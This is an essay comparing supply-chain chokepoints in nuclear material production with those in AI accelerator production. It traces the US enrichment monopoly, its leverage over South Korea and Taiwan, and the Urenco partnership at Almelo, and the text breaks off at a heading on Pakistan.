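# Where the chokepoints sit: nuclear material production in weapon states, AI chip production in Taiwan, the Netherlands and Korea

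## What a chokepoint is, and who holds those for bombs and for AI chips

In geography, a chokepoint is a strait or pass that traffic cannot avoid. Writers on economic power use the word for a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can do, that the final product needs, and that takes years to replace. Nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence both depend on such steps. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium in a form not found in nature, and in the first decades after 1945 most of the plants that could make it were in weapon states (states with their own nuclear weapons). The processors that train and run AI systems need printing machines from the Netherlands, memory mostly from South Korea (Korea, from here on) and factories mostly in Taiwan. None of the three has nuclear weapons, and China claims Taiwan as its own territory.

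### Making bomb material

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (a variety of an element with its own atomic weight) that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for a bomb. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so a plant has to separate them by weight, and their weights differ by little more than 1 percent. Early plants turned uranium into a gas and pumped it through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. Later plants spin the gas in centrifuges. One pass changes the mix very little, so operators chain hundreds or thousands of units together. A plant that leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste needs about 218 kilograms of natural uranium to make one kilogram at 90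 percent. By the time the material has reached 4 percent, only about 24 kilograms remain, and the plant has already done about two-thirds of the separation work. A plant built for reactor fuel therefore has most of what is needed to make bomb material, though its operators would have to rearrange it.

Reprocessing is part of a different route, which uses a reactor. There, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, a few kilograms of which are enough for a weapon. Reprocessing extracts the plutonium from the used fuel. Operators chop up the fuel, dissolve it in nitric acid and mix the solution with an organic solvent, which takes up the uranium and plutonium and leaves the waste behind. A further step separates the plutonium from the uranium. Because plutonium is a different element, it can be separated chemically, without the long chains of machines that enrichment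 requires. Radiation makes the process difficult. Used fuel fresh from the reactor would soon kill anyone who stood beside it unshielded, so operators have to handle it remotely, behind thick concrete.

### Making an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks and joined to its own fast memory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that governments take such an interest in accelerators because a seller can withhold a physical chip, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs its accelerators and has other companies make them. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a Georgetown University policy brief, Khan (2021) counted more than 1,000 steps between basic research and finished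 chip, only a few of which matter here.

In a chip factory, or fab, machines lay a thin film on a disc of silicon, print a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating and etch the pattern into the film, then repeat the process for the next layer. The printing step is called lithography. Finer lines require light of a shorter wavelength, and for the finest patterns chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in the previous generation of machines. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so an EUV scanner works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds these scanners (Lin, *Beyond TSMC and EUV*).

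A leading-edge fab mass-produces chips using the most advanced manufacturing process. The industry names process generations in nanometres ("7 nm", "5 nm"), and each generation fits roughly twice as many transistors into the same area as the one before. Running a leading-edge fab takes know-how as well as machines, and that know-how is concentrated in a few places. Costs also rise with each generation. According to Khan, the market therefore has room for only a handful of leading-edge firms. In January 2021 Khan named three: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of Korea and Intel of the United States.

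A processor can't do its work while it is waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by delivering data from a whole stack of memory chips at once over a very wide path. To build a stack, memory makers grind chips down until they are thinner than a hair, pile up eight or more of them, and run vertical connections through the silicon. Advanced packaging then joins the stacks to the processor. The stacks and processor usually sit side by side on a silicon base with much finer wiring than a circuit board, and the short distance between them keeps the data moving fast enough. Processors and memory don't form an accelerator until they are packaged together, so a lack of packaging could stop all shipments even if a fab made perfect chips for months.

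### Applying the tests

The first test, how few suppliers there are, is the easiest to measure. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint, uses the index that American competition authorities use, which squares each supplier's percentage share of the market and adds up the squares. A single supplier scores 10,000, four equal ones score 2,500, and the authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174, while the use of frontier AI models, the layer that gets most of the public attention, scores only about 1,150. These figures are less exact than they look, since 8,100 is just 90 squared, from an estimate that one firm does about 90% of the packaging, but their order is hard to dispute.

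A product with a high score can still be a weak chokepoint if other countries can readily make it. Japan holds 88 percent of the market for the devices that handle silicon discs inside a fab, on Lin's figures from about 2021, but Lin ranks them low as a chokepoint because they are fairly simple and several other countries make them. Fishman's *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026) describes the better-known case of medical masks. At the start of 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China. When China kept its masks at home, American stores ran out, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Masks could be replaced too quickly to be a chokepoint, whatever China's market share, whereas a new rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to reach production.

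EUV lithography meets all the criteria, though less clearly on substitutes. The machines have a single supplier. Khan put the limit of the older machines at about 7 nm and judged EUV necessary for mass production at 5 nm. That judgment is about mass production, and a fab may be able to make chips that it can't make profitably. According to reports that Lin cites, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made 7 nm chips for Huawei phones with the older technology. Khan's centre estimated in 2021 that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines and might never manage it, but allowed that "a surprise is possible".

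Enrichment around 1960 is a more complicated case. Outside the communist states, American plants made nearly all the enriched uranium, and Britain had a smaller plant for its own programme. Replacing the American supply took years even for a rich and determined state. France began building its plant at Pierrelatte around 1960 and got weapon-grade uranium from it in 1967. Whether there was a substitute depended on what the customer wanted. American-type power reactors needed enriched fuel, but Britain, France and Canada all built reactors that ran on natural uranium. A state that wanted a bomb could use plutonium instead of enriched uranium, as France did for its first test in 1960.

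Enrichment and reprocessing are alternative routes to a bomb, so a supplier who wants to keep others from building one has to control both. Current AI accelerators need lithography, fabrication, memory and packaging in sequence, so whoever can stop any one of these steps can stop all new production, though accelerators already running in data centres would keep running. Each country that hosts a step can therefore do more harm than its share of the work would suggest, and an attacker has more possible targets.

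### Legal power over a hub

Political scientists call the use of such positions weaponized interdependence. The term comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which starts from how economic networks grow. A newcomer tends to connect to whichever bank, exchange or supplier already has the most connections, because it offers the most partners and experience. After some years a few hubs carry most of the traffic, and no single firm can leave them without serious harm to its business. A state with power over a hub can then watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or limit and punish others' use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the idea more broadly, as an actor exploiting its position in a network to gain bargaining power.

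According to Farrell and Newman, a state can use a hub as a chokepoint only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that let it act. Their two cases differ on the second condition. SWIFT, which banks use to send each other payment messages, has its headquarters near Brussels. The United States and its European allies together had the jurisdiction and laws to cut a country off from it, as long as they agreed. For the internet, American law let the US government obtain information from the companies at the hubs but gave it no power to order them to shut another state out.

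Chips are not one of these cases. Farrell and Newman mention supply chains mainly in passing, on evidence they describe as anecdotal, and the mechanism is somewhat different. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks do, while a chipmaker buys from ASML because nobody else makes the machine. The two conditions still apply well enough to chips. The first is "physical or legal" jurisdiction, and the difference between physical and legal matters a great deal for chips because one government can have a plant on its soil while another has the power to command it.

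ASML's scanners show that the country where a chokepoint sits may not be the only one that controls it. The machines leave the Netherlands under Dutch export licences, and in 2019 the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence for shipping EUV scanners to China. But their light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers come from the United States and Germany, and Khan listed these parts as ones the American and German governments could also control. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also applies its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, so a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan may need an American licence before it can go to China. Even so, the Dutch could refuse to join American controls, and Khan proposed a fallback built on American and Japanese machines in case they did. Farrell and Newman expected only the United States, the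 European Union and increasingly China to benefit from hubs, with other states able at most to disrupt them. That description fits Korea and Taiwan well. In the 1950s, by contrast, the American government owned the country's enrichment plants, wrote the export rules and had the bombs.

Fishman also requires that the holder be able to hurt its target far more than itself. His example is Chinese rare earths, which earned China about $3.4 billion in exports in 2024. American government researchers estimate that losing 30 percent of the supply of just one, neodymium, would cost the United States over $600 billion in output. The ratio is rough because it compares a year's sales with a modelled loss, but the American loss would clearly be much larger. This requirement concerns whether a state can use its chokepoint without doing too much harm to itself. A fab in Taiwan remains a chokepoint for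 its customers even if closing it would ruin Taiwan, and an enemy who wants the fab gone need not care about the harm to Taiwan.

### Who would defend the plants

A weapon state can threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who attacks its plants. Other hosts rely on their own conventional forces and on a security guarantee, which is a stronger state's promise, by treaty or by policy, to defend them.

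| Chokepoint | Main host | Nuclear weapons of its own? | Security guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment, 1945 to about 1970 (outside the communist states) | United States | Yes | Its own arsenal; NATO from 1949 |
| Reprocessing, same period | Mostly the weapon states | Yes | Their own arsenals; NATO as well for the United States, Britain and France |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands | No | NATO membership |
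| High-bandwidth memory | Korea | No | Mutual defence treaty with the United States, signed in 1953 |
| Leading-edge fabs | Taiwan | No | Taiwan Relations Act of 1979; no treaty duty to defend |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | No | The same |

"Mostly" in the second row allows for exceptions such as Belgium, which hosted a European reprocessing plant from the mid-1960s, and India, which had one of its own about ten years before its first nuclear test.

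The promises get weaker down the table, though none is automatic. Under Article 5 of the NATO treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each ally then takes "such action as it deems necessary". The Korean treaty commits each side to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes, and the American troops stationed in the country make it harder for the United States to stay out of a war there. The Taiwan Relations Act is an American statute, which Congress passed after the United States moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing. It provides for the sale of defensive arms to Taiwan, declares any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force a matter of grave concern, and requires the United States to maintain the capacity to resist such force. It does not commit the United States to using that capacity. Two of the four chip steps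 therefore depend mainly on Taiwan, which has the weakest promise and is claimed by China, a nuclear-armed neighbour.

### How a chokepoint is lost

Most chokepoints in history have ended because others copied what the holder controlled or found a way around it. When Britain controlled the undersea telegraph cables before the First World War, Germany worked on wireless, a case that Farrell and Newman take from the historian Heidi Tworek. After the United States shut Russian firms out of parts of its financial system in 2014, China built its own payment network, though it was not the target. Fishman expects every further use of a chokepoint to prompt more of this. The process is slow, and the product stays available throughout. The old holder loses only its leverage, and the world ends up with two suppliers instead of one.

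An army can also seize the plant, and its output then depends on whether the new owner can run it. The attacker, the host or an ally of the host can instead destroy the plant, and then nobody has the output until somebody rebuilds it. Finally, an undamaged plant can be cut off. Fishman describes how Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 by hitting a small number of ships with cheap drones and missiles, after which tankers carrying other Gulf states' oil stayed away. A fab can be cut off in the same way, since it has to ship its chips out and bring its supplies in. Khan compares photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, to printer ink, because a fab uses it up continually and loses capacity when deliveries stop. Paying more does not make up for missing supplies. Akimitsu points out that such inputs are so small a part of the final product's cost that even a steep rise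 in their price would barely affect it, but the product cannot be made without them.

Engineers in any country with enough money and patience can start copying a machine, wherever the original is. Whether someone can seize the machine, destroy it or cut off access to it depends on where it is and who is willing to fight for that territory. Those three possibilities are the main concern here.

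## The American enrichment monopoly and how it ended

The United States lost its enrichment monopoly because other countries built their own plants and its customers switched to them, not because an enemy bombed or seized American plants. While the monopoly lasted, American officials could attach conditions to the reactor fuel their allies needed. This helped them stop nuclear weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, both of which now host chip chokepoints.

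### Where the plants stood

The United States enriched its uranium at three government-owned plants, near Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. The wartime bomb programme built the first. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the programme, added the other two in the 1950s to supply a fast-growing arsenal. All three used the porous-barrier method, called gaseous diffusion, and at full load they together drew about 6,000 megawatts of electricity, roughly the output of six large power reactors. In 1964 the government decided it had enough highly enriched uranium for weapons and stopped making more, which freed a lot of capacity for reactor fuel.

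The other weapon states also kept their plants at home. The Soviet Union had four enrichment plants, in the Urals and Siberia. Britain enriched uranium at Capenhurst in north-west England, France at Pierrelatte in the Rhône valley, and China at Lanzhou, where it made the uranium for its first bomb in 1964. The United States reprocessed spent fuel mainly at Hanford in Washington State and Savannah River in South Carolina, the Soviet Union at Mayak in the Urals, Britain at Windscale on the Irish Sea, and France at Marcoule and later La Hague.

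No state without nuclear weapons enriched uranium on an industrial scale before the 1970s, when Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company, opened a plant in the Netherlands. Reprocessing spread earlier. Thirteen European countries owned Eurochemic, a plant at Mol in Belgium that ran from 1966 to 1974. India opened a plant at Trombay, near Bombay, in the mid-1960s, and it supplied the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test. West Germany opened a small plant at Karlsruhe in 1971, and Japan opened a larger, French-designed one at Tokai in 1977. *Korean Reprocessing*, a secret memorandum by two senior State Department officials (Habib and Lord, 1975), reported that by November 1975 about fifteen states without nuclear weapons had small reprocessing plants or had announced plans for them.

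Until about 1970, the weapon states did practically all of the world's enrichment and most of its reprocessing. The reprocessing plants elsewhere were small next to Hanford, but a bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium. Reprocessing spread more easily than enrichment because the chemistry was public. The United States and other countries had presented much of it at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, while the American government kept the design of its enrichment barriers secret. To prevent reprocessing, American officials needed some control over the fuel going into the plants.

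### Fuel with conditions

After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, the United States offered nuclear technology to countries that promised to use it peacefully. Korea signed such an agreement in February 1956 and got six kilograms of low-enriched uranium for a training reactor (Choi and Lee, 2024, *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*). In return, it could not enrich or reprocess with American material or equipment without US consent, and the United States kept control over the storage of leftover fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, took on the inspections.

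Power reactors turned these arrangements into a large business. A foreign utility bought natural uranium and paid the AEC to enrich it. An American-type reactor needs about a third of its fuel replaced every year, so customers had to keep buying enrichment. By June 1974 the AEC had contracts for 99 foreign reactors and 208 American ones, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), a law-review article, describes how the government could set prices and conditions freely as long as it had no competitors.

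Foreign owners of American-enriched uranium needed American consent to extract plutonium from the used fuel, even in a plant bought from another supplier. Reactors that ran on natural uranium needed nothing from Oak Ridge, so their used fuel carried no American conditions, and any restrictions had to come from whoever had sold the reactor or the uranium. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States a similar hold over chips to the one it had over enriched fuel.

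### South Korea's French plant

In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. In *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, a collection of declassified documents, Burr (2017) follows the historian Se Young Jang in calling this a major reason why President Park Chung-hee decided to start a secret weapons programme. South Korean scientists went to France in May 1972 to arrange to buy reprocessing technology, according to the chronology in Ostermann and Person's *After Détente* (2011). South Korea was also negotiating with Canada for a research reactor and a CANDU, a power reactor that runs on natural uranium. The French plant would extract the plutonium produced in the Canadian reactors.

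In January 1975 the Korean ambassador in Ottawa cabled Park that a CANDU reactor would allow Korea to build three to six nuclear missiles a year. He did not think Korea could do it secretly if the United States restricted the supply of uranium. *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76* (Choi 2013) quotes the cable as a sign of how difficult the plan had become. But a CANDU runs on natural rather than enriched uranium, and Canada mines plenty of it. The ambassador apparently thought the Americans had more control over uranium than their enrichment plants gave them.

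By then India's test had alarmed the suppliers, because India had made its plutonium in a Canadian reactor. In November 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger received a report warning that Korea could have a weapon by 1980. An intelligence study two months later gave a less alarming estimate of a capability within ten years. The Ford administration nevertheless decided to stop the French sale. It first got Korea to accept, in the summer of 1975, that the United States had a veto over reprocessing fuel from American-supplied reactors. Canada was insisting on a similar right over fuel from Canadian-supplied reactors. Together, the two vetoes could leave the French plant with almost no fuel it could lawfully reprocess.

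France's representative at the IAEA told the Americans that there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales, and that France would accept a cancellation if someone reimbursed the company, Saint-Gobain. The Koreans resisted much harder. When Ambassador Richard Sneider asked them to cancel the purchase, they called the plant a training laboratory and pointed to Japan, which was buying a much larger French plant and had not ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Korea had ratified in April 1975. Sneider answered that Japan did not border North Korea. In October the deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, told the Korean ambassador that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs of the Nagasaki type. The ambassador called the point "devastating", but his government still refused to cancel.

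In their memorandum of 18 November, Habib and Lord proposed to threaten Korea's reactor programme. If Korea went ahead, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, the second American-built power reactor in Korea. The credits were to come from the Export-Import Bank, a state bank that finances American exports. The administration would also refuse permission to reprocess American fuel and warn that future government cooperation was at risk. Habib and Lord ruled out breaking the fuel contracts for Kori-1 and Kori-2 or threatening the security relationship. They worried that French firms might sell Korea reactors instead. The department's science bureau questioned how hard the United States could legitimately press an NPT member over a small plant with a plausible peaceful use. On 2 December Kissinger chose the tougher approach.

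That month the Korean government asked what nuclear help it could expect if it gave up the plant, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). Canada added that it could not sell its reactors without assurances that Korea would not build the plant, and the two countries signed an agreement in January 1976. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008), citing Korean foreign ministry papers, reports that Park gave way early that year because of strong American opposition. Kissinger agreed with his Canadian counterpart that the allies had dealt the programme a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

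Kissinger had also taken care to limit France's commercial losses. He wrote in a State Department telegram that the United States was not trying to keep French suppliers out of the Korean market for reactors and fuel fabrication. If France and Canada had not helped the United States, Korea would still have had a seller for the plant and a reactor to supply it, despite American control over enriched uranium.

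### Taiwan, twice

Taiwan began its nuclear weapons research after China's first test in 1964. Its Institute of Nuclear Energy Research acquired a Canadian research reactor fuelled with natural uranium, similar to the one India used for its bomb, and set up a small reprocessing laboratory. In 1976, after American protests, Chiang Ching-kuo, then premier, promised that Taiwan would not reprocess. American experts inspected the institute the following year and were not satisfied. The United States then made Taiwan dismantle the laboratory, give up its plutonium and shut down the reactor for a time. In 1978 Taiwan made a further promise to the United States, covering both reprocessing and enrichment.

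Work resumed in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director and a CIA informant, left for the United States. Chiang, by then president, died the same month, and American officials put their demands to his successor, Lee Teng-hui. Lee agreed to close the reactor for good and to abandon a new facility for handling irradiated fuel.

Neither government has resumed a weapons programme, though *Nuclear U-Turns* (Hersman and Peters, 2006) describes their ambitions as dormant and discusses what might revive them. American policy towards the two has since diverged. In its most recent nuclear agreement with the United States, Taiwan renounces making nuclear fuel altogether, a condition that only the United Arab Emirates had accepted before (Cleary, *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*). Korea has won concessions. Its 2015 agreement allowed it to research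 a form of reprocessing and to have used fuel reprocessed abroad (Park Robyug, *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation*, 2025). In late 2025 the United States went further, promising to support civil enrichment and reprocessing in Korea, a commitment that *The Future of Extended Deterrence with South Korea* (Perry World House) lists beside American endorsement of Korean nuclear-powered submarines.

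### Fuel or protection?

Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for both reactor fuel and defence, so which dependence made them give way is hard to tell. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, emphasises that building power reactors attracts monitoring, which may expose a weapons programme, and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Gene Gerzhoy, in a 2015 study of West Germany, emphasises protection. He argues that a security guarantee alone does not restrain an ally, because a frightened ally may doubt it and want a bomb anyway. The stronger state must also threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally keeps pursuing a bomb, and promise to maintain it if the ally stops.

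The timing counts against the fuel explanation for the 1970s. Korea had no power reactor in operation when Park gave up the French plant, and Taiwan had none when it dismantled its laboratory, so cutting off their fuel would not have caused blackouts. They stood to lose the nuclear power programmes they were planning, including the money to build them. For Korea, Habib and Lord wanted to threaten the credits but not the fuel contracts. Fuel supply mattered mainly because it gave the United States a veto over reprocessing.

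American protection mattered even though Habib and Lord did not want to threaten to withdraw it. They proposed telling the Koreans that cancelling the French deal was of "key importance" for the overall relationship. With American troops between him and North Korea, Park could infer that this protection might be at stake. He had told *The Washington Post* in June 1975 that Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, White House advisers Lodal and Elliott (1975) also tied the problem to the American security commitment, warning Kissinger that Korea would still have its reasons for wanting a bomb if the French deal collapsed.

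Some historians whom Choi and Lee discuss argue that Park was always willing to give up the programme in return for concessions. In their view, he held out while he negotiated and settled after Ford assured him that American troops and tactical nuclear weapons would stay. That would explain why he resisted so long over a plant he could barely use lawfully. It would also make the outcome a weaker example of supplier power, since the United States had to offer something as well as withhold something. The matter was not quite over in 1976. Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb*, report that American officials threatened to rupture the alliance over Korea's nuclear ambitions, especially those after 1975. Gerzhoy's argument requires this threat, which Habib and Lord had avoided.

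Taiwan in 1988 is better evidence that control of fuel gave the United States influence. The United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan eight years earlier, and six power reactors produced more than a third of the island's electricity. Even without a treaty, the United States was still Taiwan's main source of arms and its only likely defender. India, by contrast, bought American fuel without American protection. It tested a bomb in 1974 even though its Tarapur power station was already running on American enriched uranium. One case proves little, and India was also larger and less dependent on foreign trade, but the evidence suggests that control of fuel worked best on countries that also needed the United States to defend them.

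### How the customers left

In the early 1970s utilities ordered reactors faster than the AEC could promise to fuel them, and the 1973 oil crisis made nuclear power even more attractive. That year Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the programme, was already asking whether the AEC could meet its foreign commitments. The AEC could get somewhat more fuel from the same plants by feeding in more natural uranium and leaving more uranium-235 in the waste, which takes less separation work for each kilogram of product. With that and other changes, it estimated that it could supply reactors totalling about 320,000 megawatts. By the end of June 1974, contracts and requests had reached about 365,000 megawatts, and the AEC stopped signing long-term contracts that summer. Of the 93 requests left waiting, 78 were foreign, according to GAO figures.

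American officials understood the danger. In May 1975 Cannon, a White House adviser, told President Ford that enriched uranium would soon matter as much for energy as oil (*Expansion of the Production of Enriched Uranium*, 1975). He wrote that Kissinger needed to show the allies that the United States would remain the "free world's supplier". But the administration wanted private companies to build the next plant. The leading candidate was a group under the engineering firm Bechtel. According to a report to the government by the Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group, the group's plant would cost nearly $3 billion and start up in the early to mid-1980s. Foreign investors could own part of it but would have no access to the secret technology. Congress never approved the scheme, and the order books stayed closed for about five years.

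By then, customers could buy enrichment elsewhere. The Soviet Union had begun selling it to Western Europe in the early 1970s at slightly below the American price. An AEC letter of April 1974 in the records of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) shows that even General Electric, an American reactor builder, asked to buy Soviet enrichment. France organised Eurodif, a company with partners in Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran, and built a large diffusion plant in the Rhône valley that opened in 1979. Urenco, which used centrifuges, was also expanding.

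Congress tightened its conditions for nuclear exports just as the United States was trying to win customers back. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, a state without nuclear weapons that wanted American nuclear exports had to open all its nuclear activities to international inspection, not just those using American supplies. The Act also required the president to renegotiate existing agreements to give the United States more control over reprocessing. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that legislation of the late 1970s made the American threat of sanctions credible for the first time. He finds that sanctions have since failed to stop weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting one. This deterrent effect is easy to miss because sanctions are never imposed on a state that the threat keeps from starting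 a programme.

The same strictness gave customers with another supplier a reason to leave. Staff at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, wrote in 1979 that Europeans increasingly saw American policies as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive" and might turn to their own suppliers. India refused the full inspections that the Act demanded, and in 1982 France took over supplying fuel to Tarapur.

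American unreliability can be only part of the reason the United States lost its enrichment monopoly. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty behind Urenco in 1970, and France and its partners founded Eurodif in 1973, so the halt of 1974 cannot explain why either company exists. Both also needed working technology. France already had Pierrelatte, and the Urenco countries had spent the 1960s developing centrifuges. The article on the *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* argues that foreign competition was perhaps inevitable and that American policy hastened it.

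The halt gave the new companies customers when they most needed them. A utility turned away in 1974 could not wait five years to see whether the Americans would change their minds. But not every order was lost because customers doubted American reliability. According to another NRC paper, four of the contracts that American officials reported losing by 1979 were for reactor projects in Germany and Spain that had been cancelled or delayed.

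Technology mattered more once enrichment was no longer in short supply. A centrifuge plant uses a small fraction of the electricity that a diffusion plant needs for the same work, and American electricity had become expensive. Customers probably left so quickly in the 1970s because the United States was an unreliable supplier, and so many probably stayed away because foreign enrichment was cheaper. Oak Ridge stopped enriching in 1985, Portsmouth in 2001 and Paducah in 2013. After that, the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States was Urenco's in New Mexico.

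## Almelo: enrichment in a state without nuclear weapons

Urenco, which owns the New Mexico plant, began in Europe, and one of its first two plants was at Almelo, in the eastern Netherlands near the German border. From the 1970s the Netherlands, which had no nuclear weapons, had machines that operators could have adapted to make bomb material. The problems came from the partners in Urenco, who disagreed about whom to supply, and from a metallurgist who took the designs home to Pakistan, but no army tried to seize or destroy the plant.

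### Three owners, three vetoes

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty at Almelo on 4 March 1970 to pool their work on centrifuges. An enrichment plant on German soil was still sensitive 25 years after the war, so West Germany put its first pilot plant at Almelo, next to the Dutch one. The British plant was at Capenhurst.

Each country had the right to a third of the joint business. State-owned British Nuclear Fuels took the British third, and a private company, Uranit, took the German one. The Dutch third went to Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), in which the Dutch state had a majority. The split has remained equal, though some of the shareholders have changed. By 2013 the owners were UCN, the British government, and the German utilities RWE and E.ON (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). That year the Dutch government announced that it would sell its share, on conditions that included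 safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it never did.

The shares determined how profits were divided, but a Joint Committee with one representative from each government decided on exports, and its decisions had to be unanimous. Under the treaty, printed in the UK government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), nobody could send centrifuge know-how, equipment or enriched uranium outside the three countries without the committee's approval. Its approval was also needed for licences to use the technology abroad, the sites of major plants and any change in the make-up of the joint companies. The Dutch could therefore stop Britain from exporting a centrifuge or West Germany from building a major plant at home.

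A partner could not quickly escape a veto by leaving. The partners had agreed not to exploit centrifuges commercially outside the collaboration, and none could give notice to withdraw until the treaty had been in force for ten years, in July 1981. They had also promised that nothing from the collaboration would help a state without nuclear weapons to get them. That promise covered the Netherlands and West Germany themselves, but not Britain, which already had nuclear weapons. Another clause prohibited the joint companies from making weapon-grade uranium for anyone's nuclear weapons.

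In 1980 Urenco was still a small supplier. The industry measures enrichment in separative work, the amount of sorting needed to get from one concentration of uranium-235 to another. Urenco could do about 460 tonnes of it a year, a junior energy minister told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1980). That was enough for about four large reactors, and less than a thirtieth of American capacity. Apart from utilities in the three partner countries, the minister named only one customer, Brazil.

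### Fuel for Brazil

In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil eight power reactors and the technology for enrichment and reprocessing, a deal worth about 12 billion marks. Brazil had wanted Urenco's centrifuges, but Britain and the Netherlands vetoed the transfer. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021), a history based on German and Brazilian archives, cites a Brazilian admiral's testimony that the United States was behind the veto. Brazil had to accept the jet nozzle, an experimental German process that blows uranium gas along a curved wall so that the heavier molecules drift outwards. Urenco was to supply the enriched uranium for two reactors, Angra 2 and Angra 3, until the jet nozzle process worked.

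Exporting the fuel also required Dutch consent, which the government at first refused to give unless Brazil joined the NPT. It argued that even under full inspection Brazil could reprocess the used fuel and build a crude bomb, as India had done in 1974. Britain had protested strongly against exporting the technology but was ready to supply fuel under IAEA safeguards, which left the Dutch isolated.

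In December 1977 the Dutch government accepted weaker terms, and Brazil agreed to them in January. According to Hansard's *Brazil uranium supplies*, any plutonium from Urenco's fuel would be stored under an IAEA scheme. The IAEA had no such scheme, and if it still had none when the plutonium needed storing, Brazil and the three Urenco governments would agree on their own. The Dutch parliament then approved an expansion of the Almelo plant but insisted on firmer storage rules before deliveries began in 1981.

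On 7 February 1978 the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily*, a secret bulletin for senior American officials, judged Dutch leverage over Brazil to be "slight". Britain and West Germany were willing to supply Brazil regardless of what the Dutch decided, even if that destroyed their consortium with the Dutch, and other sellers were eager for the business. The two partners could have claimed enormous damages if the Dutch parliament had blocked the expansion. Some West German businessmen were sorry that it hadn't, because they wanted an excuse to push the Dutch out and build a plant at Gronau, on the German side of the border. The Dutch government had softened its position in December partly because of a recommendation in Washington to supply fuel for Angra 1, Brazil's American-built reactor.

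In March an MP asked Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, whether he would use Britain's own veto. "There is no need for a veto," he replied (Hansard (1978)). The Dutch parliament approved the supply later that year with the votes of parties holding 81 of its 150 seats. Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch archive on nuclear power, reports that critics within the governing Christian Democrats voted for it under threat of a cabinet crisis.

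The Dutch did get a concession in September, when West Germany agreed in an exchange of notes to obtain Dutch consent before it let Brazil re-export uranium from Almelo or any material made from it. The notes appear in the Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad, as *Briefwisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (1978). Brazil did not have to join the NPT, and did not do so until 1998.

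The veto on selling centrifuges to Brazil held, but the veto on fuel only got the Dutch better terms. The same unanimity rule applied to both, but Brazil could buy fuel elsewhere and had no other willing seller of a proven centrifuge. The United States had the same problem in India despite its enrichment plants and nuclear weapons, because France took over the supply of fuel to Tarapur. Four decades later, the Dutch government refused to license ASML's EUV scanners for China, and no partner could sell them instead.

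The veto on technology also did not stop Brazil from learning to enrich uranium. Its navy developed its own centrifuges in a secret programme, and the president announced the capability in 1987. Of the reactors planned under the German deal, only Angra 2 was finished, around 2000, and the jet nozzle process has never proved commercially viable.

### How the designs reached Pakistan

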